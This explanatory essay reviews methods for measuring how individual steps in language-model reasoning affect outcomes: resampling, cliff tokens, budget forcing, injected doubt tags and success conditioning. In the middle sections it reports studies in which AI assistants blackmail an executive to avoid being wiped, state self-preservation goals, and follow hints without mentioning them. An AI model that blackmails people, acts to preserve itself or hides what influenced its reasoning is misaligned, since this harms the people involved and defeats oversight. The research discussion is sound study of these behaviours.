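$$A(h,a)=P(r\mid h,a)-P(r\mid h)$$

by subtracting the share of right answers in the second set from the share in the first. With only one prefix, forcing the step and conditioning on it agree. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call the quantity the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. They also use a version in which $r$ means reaching the same answer as the original trace, right or wrong.

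One of their traces contains two sentences that both begin "Alternatively, maybe" and suggest that the model has made an error. The first didn't change the probability of the final answer. The second led the model to discover that it had given a point's position the wrong sign, and raised that probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

The rollouts "without" the step are free to include it, because the model may write it again. This dilutes the measured effect. Splitting $P(r\mid h)$ into the cases where the model writes the step and those where it doesn't gives

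$$A(h,a)=\big(1-p(a\mid h)\big)\big[P(r\mid h,a)-P(r\mid h,\text{not }a)\big]$$

After flawed reasoning, "Wait" raises the chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points compared with leaving it out. But the model writes it 60 per cent of the time anyway, so its advantage over the average chance before that step is only 0.4 × 30 = 12 points. A step that the model is certain to write has zero advantage, even if the answer depends on it. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out a logical expression that it always gets right, where each intermediate result is necessary but has zero advantage. They accept this because they want to know which steps changed the model's chance of a right answer.

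Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, compared several definitions of importance, using DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For the simplest measure, they interrupted the model before and after a sentence and made it answer at once. Calculations mattered most by this measure, but an early plan may have no effect on an immediate answer, because the model has yet to carry it out.

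The preferred measure in "Thought Anchors" lets the model finish its reasoning. The paper samples 100 rollouts from the point just before a sentence, discards those whose next sentence has a similar meaning, and compares the remaining answers with those from rollouts that include the original sentence. Without the discarding step, rollouts that restate the original sentence would dilute its measured effect. By this measure, plans and expressions of doubt, including decisions to backtrack, mattered more than calculations or recalled facts.

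Du and colleagues point out that this measure is noisy for predictable sentences. If the model writes a similar sentence in 98 of 100 rollouts, only two are left for the comparison. They also object to using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure change, because it doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards an answer or away from it, and it can grow when probability shifts between two irrelevant answers.

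All these figures are averages over rollouts. To find out whether a particular run would have ended differently, we would have to replay it with the same sampling noise.

### Few steps change the outcome

Du and colleagues sampled 50 rollouts at every step of thousands of mathematics answers by small Qwen3 models. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points, after allowing for noise. For the smallest model with thinking mode off, fewer than 2 per cent of steps in the test set qualified, and with thinking mode on, the share was even lower. Other language models did poorly when asked to find these steps from the text. A model trained for the task did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but poorly on traces that ended in a right answer.

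With thinking mode on, the share of answers that were likely to be right from the first step onwards rose from 24 to 61 per cent. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking helps because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins". But the rollouts from the first step include all the reasoning that follows, so a high probability shows that the model nearly always reaches the right answer, and it may still need the reasoning to do so.

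The position of a step matters too. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the model's answer probabilities at the end of each step and found that reasoning typically shifts sharply, often within a single step, from temporary guesses to a stable answer. Later steps left the probability of that answer unchanged, and stopping at the shift shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

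In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for single tokens that lead to failure. For seven models and 230 mathematics problems, they took one trace per problem and ran 64 rollouts from each token, unless the success rate had already stayed at zero for some time. They marked a token as a cliff if the success rate fell by more than ten percentage points plus a margin for noise. In one trace, Llama-3.1-8B wrote a 7 where it needed a 3 while factorising 1,092, and most rollouts after that token failed.

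They then ran new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff in each failed trace. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B got 60 per cent right when it started before the cliff and 23 per cent when it started after. The new rollouts matter because a token can qualify as a cliff partly through bad luck in the first set, so reusing that set would exaggerate the token's effect.

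The formula for advantage implies that a token can't lower the success rate by more than $1-p(a\mid h)$, because a fraction $p(a\mid h)$ of the rollouts from before it should contain the same token. But between 9 and 48 per cent of each model's cliffs were tokens to which the model gave a probability above 0.99. The true drop at these tokens is less than one percentage point, and a cliff requires a drop of at least 18, so most of these cliffs are probably noise. Where the success rate is near one half, chance alone would produce a large enough drop about once every few hundred tokens. Ko and colleagues also found that training a model to avoid these near-certain tokens improved it less than training it on the other cliffs, as we would expect if many of the near-certain ones were noise.

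About a third of the traces that contained a cliff still ended in the right answer. In one trace by Qwen3-4B, the success rate fell from 69 to 34 per cent at one token and from 44 to 16 per cent at another. Neither cliff was at the arithmetic error. The rate then recovered to 80 per cent after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

Some of the movement in such curves is sampling noise. With 50 rollouts, the standard error of a success rate can be 7 percentage points, and that of the difference between two rates 10 points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) generated 1.77 billion tokens of rollouts from two 8-billion-parameter models on 100 multiple-choice questions. The answer probabilities seemed to jump at every step when estimated from few rollouts, but with hundreds they were smooth except for a few abrupt changes. The differences between repeated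 estimates shrank with the square root of the number of rollouts, as expected of sampling noise.

Neighbouring positions are usually similar, so Bigelow and colleagues could pool their rollouts between the abrupt changes. For the Llama model, with estimates at every fourth token and 30 or fewer rollouts per position, pooling helped as much as running three to five times as many rollouts. It didn't help around the largest changes.

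*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) defines a forking token as one that would lead to a very different outcome if it were replaced with another. At each position, the paper's method forces each likely token in turn, samples continuations, and weights the results by the tokens' probabilities. This shows the outcomes each token would lead to and the outcomes of the model's ordinary sampling.

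*Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a search for what it calls pivotal tokens that takes less compute. It estimates the success rate at both ends of a passage, splits the passage if the two rates differ enough, and repeats this on the parts until it reaches single tokens. The search misses a drop followed by an equal recovery, because the rates at the two ends are then the same. This may happen often, since *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found that a trace's chance of success often falls and rises again as the model goes off on a tangent and returns.

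### Handwritten and resampled sentences

In many experiments on reasoning, researchers insert a sentence that they wrote or took from another trace. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that such off-policy edits can greatly understate the effect of a reasoning step. In their main scenario, an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to wipe it. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts from each sentence. Another language model judged whether each rollout ended in blackmail.

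The traces were selected because they ended in blackmail, so the averages may not reflect the models' usual reasoning in this scenario. This selection does not affect the estimate for each individual prefix.

They then inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt, raising ethical concerns or suggesting alternatives. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from other models or from the same model in a different context. For the on-policy version, they had the model resample the next sentence at the chosen position many times and kept the samples with the intended meaning. The off-policy sentences hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail, or whistleblowing in a second scenario. The resampled sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

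They also checked whether the text immediately around the insertion ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it without changing course, or changed plan. The table gives the percentages in that order.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 / 10.7 / 64.7 | 14.0 / 7.5 / 78.5 | 9.2 / 26.2 / 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 / 9.7 / 64.2 | 25.7 / 3.8 / 70.5 | 24.2 / 25.9 / 49.9 |
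| Same model, other context | 27.6 / 10.3 / 62.0 | 17.8 / 4.5 / 77.8 | 22.5 / 28.9 / 48.6 |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4 / 21.1 / 67.4 | 7.1 / 5.5 / 87.4 | 32.3 / 12.6 / 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others, but changed plan only slightly more often after resampled ones. In mathematics, they ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. However, when they rated the size of the local effect in mathematics from 0 to 5, resampled sentences scored highest, at 3.84 compared with 3.49 to 3.59 for the rest.

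These labels describe single rollouts, so they can vary even when the preceding text is the same. Among the printed examples, "However, that's speculative" appears twice after an identical prefix. The model continues as before in one case and switches to a different plan in the other.

### Choosing a sentence by its meaning

Resampling can't make a given sentence more effective, because the network receives the same tokens whoever wrote them. The larger effects of resampling must therefore come from which sentences are chosen.

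Keeping only the candidates that express doubt is conditioning within a fixed prefix. If $M$ is the set of sentences with that meaning, the chance of blackmail $b$ afterwards is

$$P(b\mid h,M)=\sum_{a\in M}\frac{p(a\mid h)}{p(M\mid h)}\,P(b\mid h,a)$$

This selection favours some wordings over others, although it can't favour some openings, as Ben's did with the restaurant reviews, because there is only one prefix. Suppose, again with invented figures, that at one point the model writes "But I'm not sure" 1 per cent of the time, and blackmail follows in 60 per cent of those cases. It writes "That could backfire, so I should ask the board instead" 3 per cent of the time, and blackmail follows in 20 per cent of those. If these are its only expressions of doubt, the resampled sentences give a blackmail rate of 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20 = 30 per cent. A researcher who inserts "But I'm not sure"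 gets 60 per cent. The sentence about asking the board reduces blackmail more because it contains an alternative plan as well as a doubt.

Macar and colleagues could be right that handwritten sentences understate the effect of doubt in a model's own reasoning, where doubts tend to concern the plan at hand. To show that handwritten sentences have less effect because they fit the context less well, they would need to compare each resampled sentence with a handwritten one whose content is equally specific. They did have an AI agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities. These still had less effect than resampled ones, which suggests that a sentence's probability isn't the whole explanation.

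The mix of wordings also changes from one prefix to the next, so "expressing doubt" isn't a single treatment with a single effect. Even the same word can serve different purposes. *Oops, Wait* (2026) separates uses of "wait" that come before the jump in the answer's probability, where the model is often exploring an alternative, from those that come after it, where the model is usually checking or restating. An average effect over both groups wouldn't accurately describe either one. The classification also depends on later text, since we can't know when "wait" appears whether the jump is still to come.

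*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) prevents a model from writing "Wait", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and similar words at any point. It reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance. Because the intervention blocks only certain words, the model can still reconsider a step using others, so the result doesn't show what would happen if it never reconsidered.

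Averages over a group of similar sentences can still be informative. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job, and grouped the sentences in its reasoning by meaning. For one CV, noting that the applicant was bilingual in English and Spanish lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 points on average. For another, sentences recalling that the decision was only whether to interview the applicant raised it by 7.5 points. "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99 per cent of the time but has almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning has already determined the answer. Like the 17-point figure for "Wait", these averages cover only the places where the model wrote such a sentence itself, so inserting one elsewhere could have a different effect.

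### When a removed idea comes back

When a sentence is deleted and the text after it is resampled, the model may repeat the deleted idea a few sentences later. Resampling then measures the effect of removing the sentence at that point, which can be small even if the answer depends on the idea. To measure how persistent an idea is, Macar and colleagues resampled again from wherever it reappeared, until it no longer came back. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least persistent, usually disappearing after one to four rounds.

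They then measured the effect of removing an idea completely, using only rollouts in which no similar sentence appears later. This selects rollouts by their later text, which also reflects where the reasoning is heading. Suppose that after we delete a self-preservation sentence, half the rollouts turn hostile and end in blackmail 90 per cent of the time, while the other half turn cooperative and end in blackmail 10 per cent of the time. The overall blackmail rate is 50 per cent. Suppose also that the idea returns in 80 per cent of the hostile rollouts and 20 per cent of the cooperative ones, but has no effect on the outcome in either group.

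Out of 100 rollouts, the idea stays absent in 10 hostile and 40 cooperative ones. Of these 50, 9 hostile and 4 cooperative rollouts end in blackmail, a rate of 26 per cent. Removing the idea seems to have cut the rate from 50 to 26 per cent, but the removal had no effect. The rate fell because using only these rollouts changed the mix of hostile and cooperative reasoning.

To avoid this, we could replace the sentence each time the idea returns, continue from there, and count every rollout. This intervenes wherever the idea comes up, just as masking blocks a token without changing the text before it. In the example, it would leave the rate at 50 per cent.

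The measured effect of self-preservation statements was very small, with a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50 per cent, this corresponds to a change of two to four percentage points. Selection of the kind in the example would exaggerate the effect, so it can't explain a result near zero. Selection in the other direction could hide a real effect, though. Macar and colleagues also inserted self-preservation sentences directly, both off-policy and by resampling, and the blackmail rate hardly changed. This insertion test is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the model wrote later.

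Selection is a more serious problem for their finding that plans matter most. One of their examples of a plan is to threaten to expose the affair unless the executive cancels the wipe. Rollouts that never contain a similar plan will seldom end in blackmail, almost by definition, so the measure would attribute a large effect to plans even if writing them down made no difference to the outcome.

The small effect of self-preservation statements also doesn't show whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. Deleting such a statement leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, and the network can respond to them without stating a motive. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding, not definitive evidence on that question.

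### Reasoning written under a hint

Researchers can also move reasoning from one prompt to another. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They found 40 questions for which the hint made the model at least ten percentage points more likely to choose the hinted answer. For each, they picked a trace that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and added the first sentence of the trace, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 rollouts each time.

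Since the new prompt had no hint, the hint could affect the answer only through the reasoning the model had written after seeing it. As the researchers transplanted more of that reasoning, the hinted answer became more likely, usually gradually rather than with a jump at one sentence. They conclude that the hint slightly shifts many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack. Consistent with this, "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often in hinted reasoning. Because the researchers decided which prompts contained the hint, that difference is an effect of the hint.

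The gradual rise is harder to interpret, because the traces were selected for ending in the hinted answer. Even without a hint, a trace selected for its answer will tend to make that answer more likely as it goes on, and its last sentences may state it. In unselected traces, rises and falls cancel out on average, because $P(r\mid h)$ is the average of $P(r\mid h,a)$ over the steps the model might write next. So to isolate the hint's effect, we could transplant a random sample of hinted traces, whatever their answers. If the hinted answer still became more likely on average, the hint must have changed the reasoning.

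Du and colleagues tested a similar cue but left it in the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B judged 100 everyday moral conflicts, with and without a sentence suggesting the wrong verdict. At least one step was consequential in 58 per cent of the traces without the cue, but in only 15 per cent of those with it. The two results are compatible because, with the cue in the prompt, the model may be almost certain to give the suggested answer whatever it writes, so no step changes that probability much. The same reasoning could still lead a model that hasn't seen the cue to the suggested answer.

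### Edited reasoning that moved a robot

Off-policy edits don't always have small effects. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. It receives a camera image and a written instruction, writes a short piece of reasoning, then produces ten steps of movement before reasoning again. They replaced object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts at ten tasks, and success always means completing the original task.

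| Instruction | Reasoning before each movement | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The model's own, with objects replaced | 76.5% |
| Objects replaced | The model's own, from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects replaced | What the model writes for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Supplying the right reasoning when the instruction was wrong raised success by 47.8 points and helped in all ten tasks. Corrupting the reasoning when the instruction was correct lowered success by 20.8 points. In both cases, the model was unlikely to have written the inserted text itself, given its instruction.

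The improvement was smaller than Trinh and colleagues had predicted before running that condition. They expected success to be 5 to 15 points below the level with a correct instruction, but it was 38 points below. The conflict between the instruction and the reasoning may explain some of the gap, and the insertion method, which duplicated the markers around the reasoning, may also have contributed. These markers contain no information about the task, so they can't explain why the robot went back to the original goal, but they may have changed how often it succeeded. The comparison also combines removing the wrong reasoning with supplying correct reasoning, and a run with no reasoning would separate the two effects.

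The results probably differ from those of the blackmail experiments because the robot model had little else to rely on. All ten robot tasks take place in the same scene, so the image doesn't show which one to do. When the instruction was wrong, only the inserted reasoning contained the right goal. The researchers also replaced the reasoning before every set of movements, so the model could not return to its own plan in later reasoning. A sentence of doubt inserted once into a long trace adds little information, and the model can ignore it or contradict it in later sentences.

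Earlier runs on other groups of tasks support the first part of this explanation. Corrupting the reasoning lowered performance by 19.3 points in the group where only the text determines the goal, but by 3.2 to 6.2 points in three groups where the text determines less, such as which of two identical bowls to pick up.

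## Should one steer a model by inserting words or by selecting outputs?

Someone who wants a certain kind of text from a model can insert words that usually accompany it, or let the model write freely and keep only the outputs of that kind. Inserting a word helps only if the word changes what comes after it. Selection can work even if no word has such an effect, but it requires a way to recognise good outputs and a model that produces some. Confusing the two methods can make results worse. In the invented example with "Wait", runs without the word were right more often, yet stopping the model from writing it lowered accuracy.

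### Inserting doubt

People tend to check calculations they doubt, so doubt is an obvious choice of what to insert. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tried this on four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they wrote two percentages for their confidence, one in that step and one in all the work so far.

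Theron removed the percentages and gave the solutions and the correct answers to another model, Claude Opus 5.5, which located the first wrong step in 2,017 solutions. On a standard test set, Claude had picked the same step as human annotators in 85 of 100 flawed solutions.

The models' confidence hardly changed when they made mistakes. At the first wrong step, their average confidence in the solution so far was still between 95.1 and 99.9 per cent. Theron measured how well confidence separates wrong steps from sound ones using AUROC, the probability that a random wrong step gets a lower confidence than a random sound one, with ties counting as half. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the four models scored between 0.500 and 0.561, where chance is 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored highest. Its confidence fell by ten points or more at only 8.7 per cent of its first errors and at 4.1 per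 cent of matched sound steps, so a fall that large roughly doubled the odds of an error.

Theron then cut solutions off just after a wrong step, filled in both percentages, and had the model continue eight times from each version. He did the same after sound steps at similar depths, for a total of 27,568 continuations. The table gives the share of continuations that ended in the right answer.

| Model | Wrong step, model's own tags | Wrong step, 95% tags | Wrong step, 10% tags | Sound step, 95% tags | Sound step, 10% tags |
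|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4 | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

After a wrong step, the 10 per cent tags produced 3.7 to 22.5 points more correct answers than the 95 per cent tags. Both tags have the same form, so the difference must come from the number. The gain over the model's own tags, which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to intervene at all, was 1.8 to 21.5 points.

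In another version, the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever the model's confidence in the solution so far fell below 50 per cent. With 10 per cent tags after a wrong step, success rose to 38.5 per cent for Phi-4 and 32.5 per cent for Llama. But after a sound step, the low tags lowered Llama's success rate by 22.8 points, the largest drop in the study. Llama used words such as "mistake" or "recalculate" in 92.3 per cent of its continuations from wrong steps and 91.7 per cent of those from sound ones, so the tags made it recheck its work whether or not there was an error.

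This is a single-author preprint. The models are small by current standards and had no special training in long reasoning. The Phi-4 results rest on only 25 flawed solutions, and the 24.5 per cent figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.5 to 38.0. Theron placed the tags using a judge that had seen the correct answer, which a model doesn't have in ordinary use.

### How a poor signal can be a strong cause

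A fire alarm with a dead smoke sensor is silent whether or not there is a fire, so nobody can use it to detect one. But if somebody presses the button, people still leave the building, even when there is no fire.

The two properties come from different factors in the chain rule. Whether a tag is a good signal depends on $p(a\mid h)$, the probability that the model writes it after a given prefix. Seeing the tag changes the odds of an error by

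$$\frac{P(\text{error}\mid a)}{P(\text{sound}\mid a)}=\frac{P(a\mid\text{error})}{P(a\mid\text{sound})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{error})}{P(\text{sound})}$$

If a model writes "10%" after one step in 1,000, whether the step is sound or flawed, the first ratio on the right is one, and the tag carries no information about errors. Inserting the tag can still affect what the model writes next, because $p(y\mid h,a)$, the probability of what follows, can differ greatly between "10%" and "95%". Since the tag is equally likely after every prefix, selecting the rare runs in which the model wrote "10%" would give the same results as inserting it, but would take 1,000 times as much compute.

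Theron leaves open why the models' stated confidence is so uninformative. The models may be unable to recognise the errors, they may be committed to what they have just written, or they may have internal uncertainty that the percentages don't reflect. The last possibility is easy to test by reading the probabilities of the different percentages directly, since a single sampled number hides most of the distribution it came from. If a model gave "10%" a probability of 0.001 after sound steps and 0.004 after flawed ones, nearly every sampled tag would still be high, but the probabilities would show a fourfold difference.

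Because low tags hurt sound reasoning, they pay off only if something else can find the errors. Let $g$ be the gain after a wrong step and $l$ the loss after a sound one. If a fraction $\pi$ of the steps that a monitor flags are really wrong, inserting doubt at flagged steps helps on average when

$$\pi g>(1-\pi)\,l,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

Under the original instructions, Theron puts this threshold at 36 per cent for Qwen, 45 for Phi-4, 56 for Llama and 67 for Mistral. These figures compare the low tags with 95 per cent tags. If we measure Mistral's gain against its own tags and assume its loss stays the same, its threshold rises to 81 per cent. False alarms also accumulate over a solution. A monitor that wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound steps has a 23 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm over five sound steps.

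### Making a model wait

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, the best-known way to insert doubt, in *s1*. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning, then controlled how long it reasoned. The model writes a marker when it has finished reasoning and is about to answer. A program can insert the marker early to make the model stop reasoning, or block the marker and add "Wait" to make it continue. In one of their examples, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", the program adds "Wait", and the model recounts and finds three.

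On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, accuracy rose from 50 to 57 per cent, which means the model solved 17 problems instead of 15. With the marker blocked twice, the model solved 16 problems when "Wait" was added, and 15 each with "Hmm", "Alternatively" and no added word. On a set of 500 other problems, adding "Wait" left accuracy unchanged at 93.0 per cent, while blocking the marker without adding a word lowered it to 90.2. So the evidence that the word itself helps was weak from the start.

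They also tried selecting by length, and got the opposite trend. They sampled answers to the AIME problems until every one was below a chosen number of tokens, and repeated this for several limits. With budget forcing, accuracy rose with length, at an average slope of 15 on their scale. With selection, it fell, at a slope of −35. After inspecting one of the questions, they suggested that short answers tend to be those where the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. Conditioning on a short answer therefore favours good openings, whereas forcing the model to continue leaves the opening as it was. (The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because their standard evaluations always took the most likely token, while selection required random sampling.)

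Later tests of budget forcing have given mixed results. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly added "Wait" to the reasoning of three small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. On school mathematics, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at about 16,000 tokens. Its final answers also became much more varied.

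They call the early gain an illusion, arguing that more varied answers will hit the right one more often for a while even if the reasoning is no better. They support this with a model in which answers are points on a line around a single peak of reward, which isn't a natural way to represent a mathematics problem. Even if they are right about the cause, five more correct answers in every hundred is still a gain for anyone who wants correct answers.

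Their comparison with selection is more useful. About 40 separate attempts of the usual length fit within 16,000 tokens. Taking the most common answer among such attempts raised accuracy by 10.1 per cent, while using the same number of tokens on a single run with repeated "Wait" lowered it by 11.8 per cent. Muennighoff and colleagues had concluded the opposite because voting among 64 answers couldn't match their model. But those 64 answers came from the model before its training on the 1,000 questions, so the comparison mixed the effects of training and forcing.

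Larger models don't necessarily benefit more from budget forcing. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it made little difference to the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and could lower the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter one.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) has a result much like Theron's. When models changed direction on their own, the change didn't reliably help, even when they were uncertain. But adding a cue to reconsider raised their accuracy in mathematics from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent. The cue turned 50,574 wrong answers into right ones and 23,500 right answers into wrong ones. It added less than half a percentage point on crosswords.

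The effect of "Wait" also depends on how developers trained the model. During reinforcement learning, they usually limit the length of each answer to save computation, and an answer cut off by the limit gets no reward. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. At that length, the trained model beat the original by 34.8 points on AIME problems. When both could write up to 64,000 tokens, the trained model scored 30.2 points lower, because it still gave short answers while the original used the extra tokens.

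They tried to undo this by removing the trained model's final answer and adding "Wait", up to four times. With the 64,000-token limit, accuracy didn't change on AIME but rose by 2.7 points on science questions and 5.0 on programming. Forcing the original model to stop was more effective. Whenever it reached 4,000 tokens without an answer, they inserted the end-of-thinking marker and a cue to answer. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points on AIME, 14.5 on programming and 56.2 on the science questions, where the model had been running out of tokens 96 per cent of the time. Some of the extra correct answers in science are probably lucky guesses, since those questions are multiple-choice, but guessing among four options can't account for a gain of 56 points.

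These studies all insert an existing word that seems likely to help. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) instead adds a new token to the vocabulary and trains its embedding with reinforcement learning. The token doesn't have to mean anything in human writing, because training adjusts the embedding based on how the token affects the outcome.

### When success includes luck

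Developers often select outputs in order to train on them. They have a model attempt many problems, keep the attempts that succeed, and train the model to imitate those. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies an exact version of this. If $S$ is success and $\pi_0$ the original model's probabilities, the new probability of an action $a$ after a history $h$ is

$$\pi_+(a\mid h)=\pi_0(a\mid h)\,\frac{P(S\mid h,a)}{P(S\mid h)}$$

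This is the lookahead rule for conditioning on a later event. When the model writes the whole text, every choice in a successful text is one the model can make again.

But the transcript of an AI agent also contains text from outside, such as search results, the output of tests and replies from users. Conditioning on success reweights that text as well. If $o$ is an observation that follows the action, then among the successful transcripts

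$$P(o\mid h,a,S)=P(o\mid h,a)\,\frac{P(S\mid h,a,o)}{P(S\mid h,a)}$$

so observations that helped are more common than they are in the world. A model can learn to imitate the actions in these transcripts but, as Russo puts it, it "cannot re-create the luck".

Suppose a safe action always returns 50, and a gamble returns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise returns nothing. We have records of 1,000 safe actions and 1,000 gambles. If we select the actions that returned 100, we get about ten records, all gambles. A model that imitates them will always gamble, for an expected return of 1. If we instead select the actions that returned 50, the model will always take the safe action and get 50. The gamble succeeds in every record selected for a return of 100, so a model that also learned to predict returns from those records would predict 100 for every gamble.

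The gamble would be the right choice if only a return of 100 were useful. Russo proves that exact conditioning on a success-or-failure event never lowers the chance of that event. Here, it raises the chance of getting 100 from 0.5 to 1 per cent. The mistake is to use a return of 100 as a substitute for a high average return. Russo warns about this for return thresholds, which count any return above a chosen level as a success. A high threshold can speed up improvement, but it also changes the goal.

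The guarantee also doesn't specify how large the improvement will be. In Russo's example, one option succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and the other 50.5 per cent, and the original policy chooses them equally often. Training on successes raises the success rate only from 50 to 50.005 per cent, because the better option is only slightly more common among the successes. It would take about 230 rounds of this training for the model to choose the better option 99 per cent of the time.

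Return-conditioned policies include a target return in the model's input. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded games or movements to predict the next action, given the history and the return the player went on to get. To use it, we set a high target return, carry out the predicted action, reduce the target by any reward received, and repeat. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this finds the best policy only when chance plays almost no part, or when the target matches what the best policy would achieve. Otherwise it favours actions with high best-case results over actions with high average results.

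*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data doesn't help. In one of its examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, even with unlimited data. The problem hadn't shown up in standard tests because they mostly used robot simulations and Atari games, where the same actions nearly always lead to the same result.

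Their remedy is to condition on something that luck doesn't influence. They prove that such a policy can reliably reach a goal exactly when conditioning on the goal doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's responses. Their method, ESPER, trains a network to sort the records into groups so that knowing a record's group doesn't help predict what the environment does next. It then labels each record with its group's average return and trains the policy on those labels. In the example with the safe 50, all the gambles, including the ten that won, would go into one group labeled 1. Asking for 50 would give the safe action, and no record would be labeled 100.

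Of the two kinds of conditioning, ESPER scored higher on all three tasks, where the best possible average score is 1. On the gambling task, ESPER scored 1.0 and conditioning on returns scored −0.02. Against a random opponent in the board game Connect Four, ESPER scored 0.99 and conditioning on returns scored 0.80. In the number puzzle 2048, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57.

A policy conditioned on a goal can also go wrong because of hidden facts. Choosing the goal is itself an action, and *Shaking the foundations* points out that this choice provides no evidence about those facts.

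### Training on a reward as conditioning

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r(x)$ the reward for a text and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

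$$J(\pi)=E_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the solution is the original model with each text reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove it, we substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z-\beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ in place of the probability of the evidence.

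The penalty determines how strong the evidence is. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 10 per cent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta=1$, ideal training would produce a model that is right 23 per cent of the time. With $\beta=0.25$ it would be right 86 per cent of the time, and with $\beta=0.1$ almost always. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the model's original distribution strictly conditioned on a right answer, which is what rejection sampling would give. At every value of $\beta$, the right answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Real training only approximates this ideal, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with simply stopping the training early.

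*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for the whole trajectory of an agent. The proof allows $\pi$ to be any distribution over trajectories, but training can change only the model's own actions. When part of the trajectory comes from outside and involves chance, the two sides of the equation separate. For a single action with a random reward, they are

$$\pi_{\text{cond}}(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,E\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid a\big],\qquad \pi_{\text{RL}}(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{E[r\mid a]/\beta}$$

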